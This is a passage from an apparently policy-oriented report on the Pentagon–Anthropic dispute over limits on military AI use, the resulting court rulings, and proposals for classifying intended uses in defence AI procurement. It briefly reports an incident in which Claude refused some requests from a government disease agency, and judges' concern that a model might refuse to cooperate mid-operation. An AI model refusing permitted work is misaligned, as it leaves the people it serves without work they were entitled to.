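The Pentagon's clause sorted uses by whether they were legal. Anthropic sorted them by whether it thought Claude could do the job safely and, for surveillance, by whether existing law was written with AI's capabilities in mind. American policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, so one that had passed senior review would be permitted under the Pentagon's clause but forbidden under Anthropic's criteria.

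The terms didn't match either. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon *system*, while Anthropic's policy referred to autonomous *warfare*, which might also include software that plans attacks without being part of any weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) adds that, as far as the public knows, the Pentagon wasn't using Claude or any other frontier model within autonomous weapons. One of the two disputed categories may therefore have had no actual uses at the time.

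The Pentagon's main argument was about control. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception to a red line. A commander could hardly plan an operation that depended on such a call. The department also cited an incident in which Claude refused some requests from the government's disease control agency. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

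Anthropic replied that its limits existed only in the contract. It couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, not from a wish to second-guess operations. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The disease agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

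Both sides had a reasonable position on the contract itself. A military needs to know that a tool will work when needed, and a manufacturer may know better than its customer that the tool isn't ready. Ordinarily, the Pentagon would have bought something else, which nobody disputed it could do. Instead, on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

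Two courts have since reached different results, partly because the Pentagon relied on two laws that define "supply chain risk" differently. One refers to sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic didn't fit that definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. The other law refers to "any person". On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under that wording, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The court found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the exclusion.

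The appeals court didn't find that Anthropic had meant any harm. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, while the dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that the government could now use its exclusion authority against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operations. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

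OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, announced hours after Hegseth's order, had a similar problem with definitions. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* quotes a red line against using OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". But the agreement refers to Directive 3000.09, which permits such weapons, and it requires human approval only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already does. If the Pentagon changed the directive, the requirement could change in practice without any amendment to the contract. Citing the version of the directive in force on a specific date would avoid this.

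OpenAI also said it would enforce the limit by running its models only in the cloud and not on weapons. Transformer points out that a drone can use a small onboard model to recognise a target while larger models in a data centre do the rest. Where a model runs is a technical property that doesn't establish what people use its output for.

A shared classification would have helped with part of the Anthropic dispute. Anthropic and the Pentagon could have written the weapons restriction as a ban on uses in which Claude selects a specific target and a weapon attacks it without an operator's approval, then checked whether the ban covered any planned use. They might have found that they disagreed about very little in practice. The classification wouldn't have settled who should decide about future uses, which seems to have mattered more to the Pentagon, and a classification of weapons doesn't cover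 domestic surveillance.

### What the supplier knows and what the buyer knows

The dispute also shows why a supplier and a state can each deny responsibility for harm. Anthropic knew a great deal about how its models fail, but it couldn't see how the Pentagon used them, and it neither ran nor supervised the tests the Pentagon helped to carry out. If such a model contributed to a wrongful strike, the supplier could say it had never tested or approved that use, and the force could say it had relied on a faulty product.

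Richard reports experts' view that vendors have no obligation to consider the law of war when they evaluate their own systems. Panellists also worried that companies selling AI increasingly shape the discussion of how to verify it. They wanted independent assessors with experience in safety engineering and military operations.

A purchase record could narrow the gap if the supplier listed the uses it had tested the system for and the buyer listed the uses it intended. A supplier might have tested a target recommender on vehicles in open desert, for example, while the buyer wanted it for a city. Both sides would see the mismatch before signing the contract and would have to agree on who would run the missing tests. An investigator would also know what each side had promised to check, though the record wouldn't make the supplier legally responsible for a strike.

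### The buyers' case against another form

Procurement officials could reasonably object that they already have enough paperwork. The budget office's guidance has nine steps for buying AI, from assembling a team with the right expertise to settling data rights when a contract ends. If a team has 40 hours of a data scientist's time for a purchase and a classification record takes eight of them, that is a fifth of its scarcest help, which might be better spent testing the product.

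Delay matters more when purchasing is fast. A three-week review adds about 3 per cent to a purchase that takes two years, but almost a quarter to one that takes 90 days. The effect would therefore be greatest on projects developed most closely with soldiers, as Maven was in its early development. A delay can also lead to deaths if the tool would have detected incoming missiles or warned of a faulty engine.

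Buyers also have reason to worry about false precision. An officer might enter "12 minutes for each case" before the supplier has designed the screen or the unit has assigned any reviewers, and someone reading the form a year later may mistake the figure for a measurement. GAO thinks it is too soon to tell which ways of buying AI work best under which conditions, so a detailed form could turn early guesses into requirements.

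These objections are persuasive against a long form for every purchase, but much less so against three short questions: who receives the output, whether it could lead to an attack, and what happens if nobody responds. A buyer who can't answer them probably isn't ready to write a tender. For the chatbot in the maintenance software, answering would take a minute and the form could end there. A buyer of targeting software would go on to complete a fuller record, which would allow "unknown" as an answer but set a deadline for replacing it.

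The form should also save work elsewhere. A team without a data scientist would have a reason to use it if selecting a class brought up standard contract terms and test cases. If the form only sent data to a headquarters database, officers would treat it as a chore and choose whatever answer let them finish.

### Remedies

Forces could get buyers to classify systems in several ways, none of which anyone seems to have compared in a trial.

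| Remedy | Why people would comply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory contract field | Nobody can sign the contract without it | Staff may copy the last answer |
| Funding gate | The programme gets no money without it | One programme can have many uses |
| Test gate | The system can't go into use without it | It comes late, when changes cost more |
| Record that the supplier completes and the buyer checks | Acceptance or payment depends on it | The supplier may not know the real use |

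The Pentagon's January strategy ordered the term "any lawful use" into every AI contract, and the department was willing to lose a major supplier over it. The Pentagon could use the same process to require every contract to state the intended uses as well. Officials could satisfy that requirement by writing "all military purposes", so the order would have to require specific answers for any use that could lead to an attack.

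Funding gates are a powerful control. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could restrict money for particular uses of AI models. But withholding money from a whole platform because one use lacks a record would also stop the platform's harmless work. Defence budgets are also already uncertain. In November, Legal 500 saw a growing risk that the Pentagon would have to run for a year on temporary funding.

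A test gate can apply to one use at a time, so it fits the risk better. It also lets the buyer move quickly at first and do the careful work once a real product exists. But the gate depends on the contract. As FEMA's planning tool shows, a buyer who didn't secure the right to further tests may have to pay extra for them or go without. Panellists at the UN webinar thought forces should treat a system that can't meet existing military safety thresholds as unsuitable, rather than lower the thresholds to let it through.

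Asking the supplier to complete the record would save the buyer's few experts time, and manufacturers of medical software already propose categories for their own products. But the supplier has a motive to choose a lenient class. If it misstates one of 20 records, a buyer who checks five at random has a 25 per cent chance of finding the mistake. It would be better to check every record that mentions targets, people or weapons, and a few of the others in case the supplier has left those words out.

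The budget office's guidance is a partial model. It directs agencies to determine early whether a system is likely to support a "high-impact" use and, if so, to state in the tender what documentation vendors must provide. The classification therefore affects what bidders have to do before the agency chooses a product. This sequence is sensible, but the category is too broad for a military buyer because it doesn't separate software that selects targets from software that describes them.

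Congress could make some of this compulsory through the annual defence bill. Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal legislation on AI since late 2022 has been part of that bill. Earlier acts already impose reporting duties for one class, autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, and must report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Both duties apply to weapons, so neither requires a report on targeting software that leaves the decision to attack to an officer.

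The latest National Defense Authorization Act in force is for fiscal year 2026 and became law in December 2025. The 2027 bill has no final text. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version on 22 July, but that a Senate vote to begin debate had failed the week before. In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate a final version.

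The House version would create a programme to identify, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, including those that arise in procurement. This could encourage classification more than a direct order would, because officials can't compare incidents without recording what each system was doing. An early draft from the House Armed Services Committee also had a section on the rapid deployment of AI models. The Senate committee's version calls for a department-wide system for deploying AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. If Congress passes the deployment provisions without the one on incidents, buyers will have more AI systems to process but no new reason to record what each is for.

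In a workable arrangement, the supplier would complete the entries on the product, such as the model, its tested uses and its known failures, and the buyer would answer the three questions about use. The contract would require the supplier to give notice of any new model. Testers outside the buying office would check the whole record before any use that could lead to an attack began, and they would need the authority to block that use. A force could try this on its next 20 purchases and compare the time taken and the mistakes testers found with those for the previous 20.
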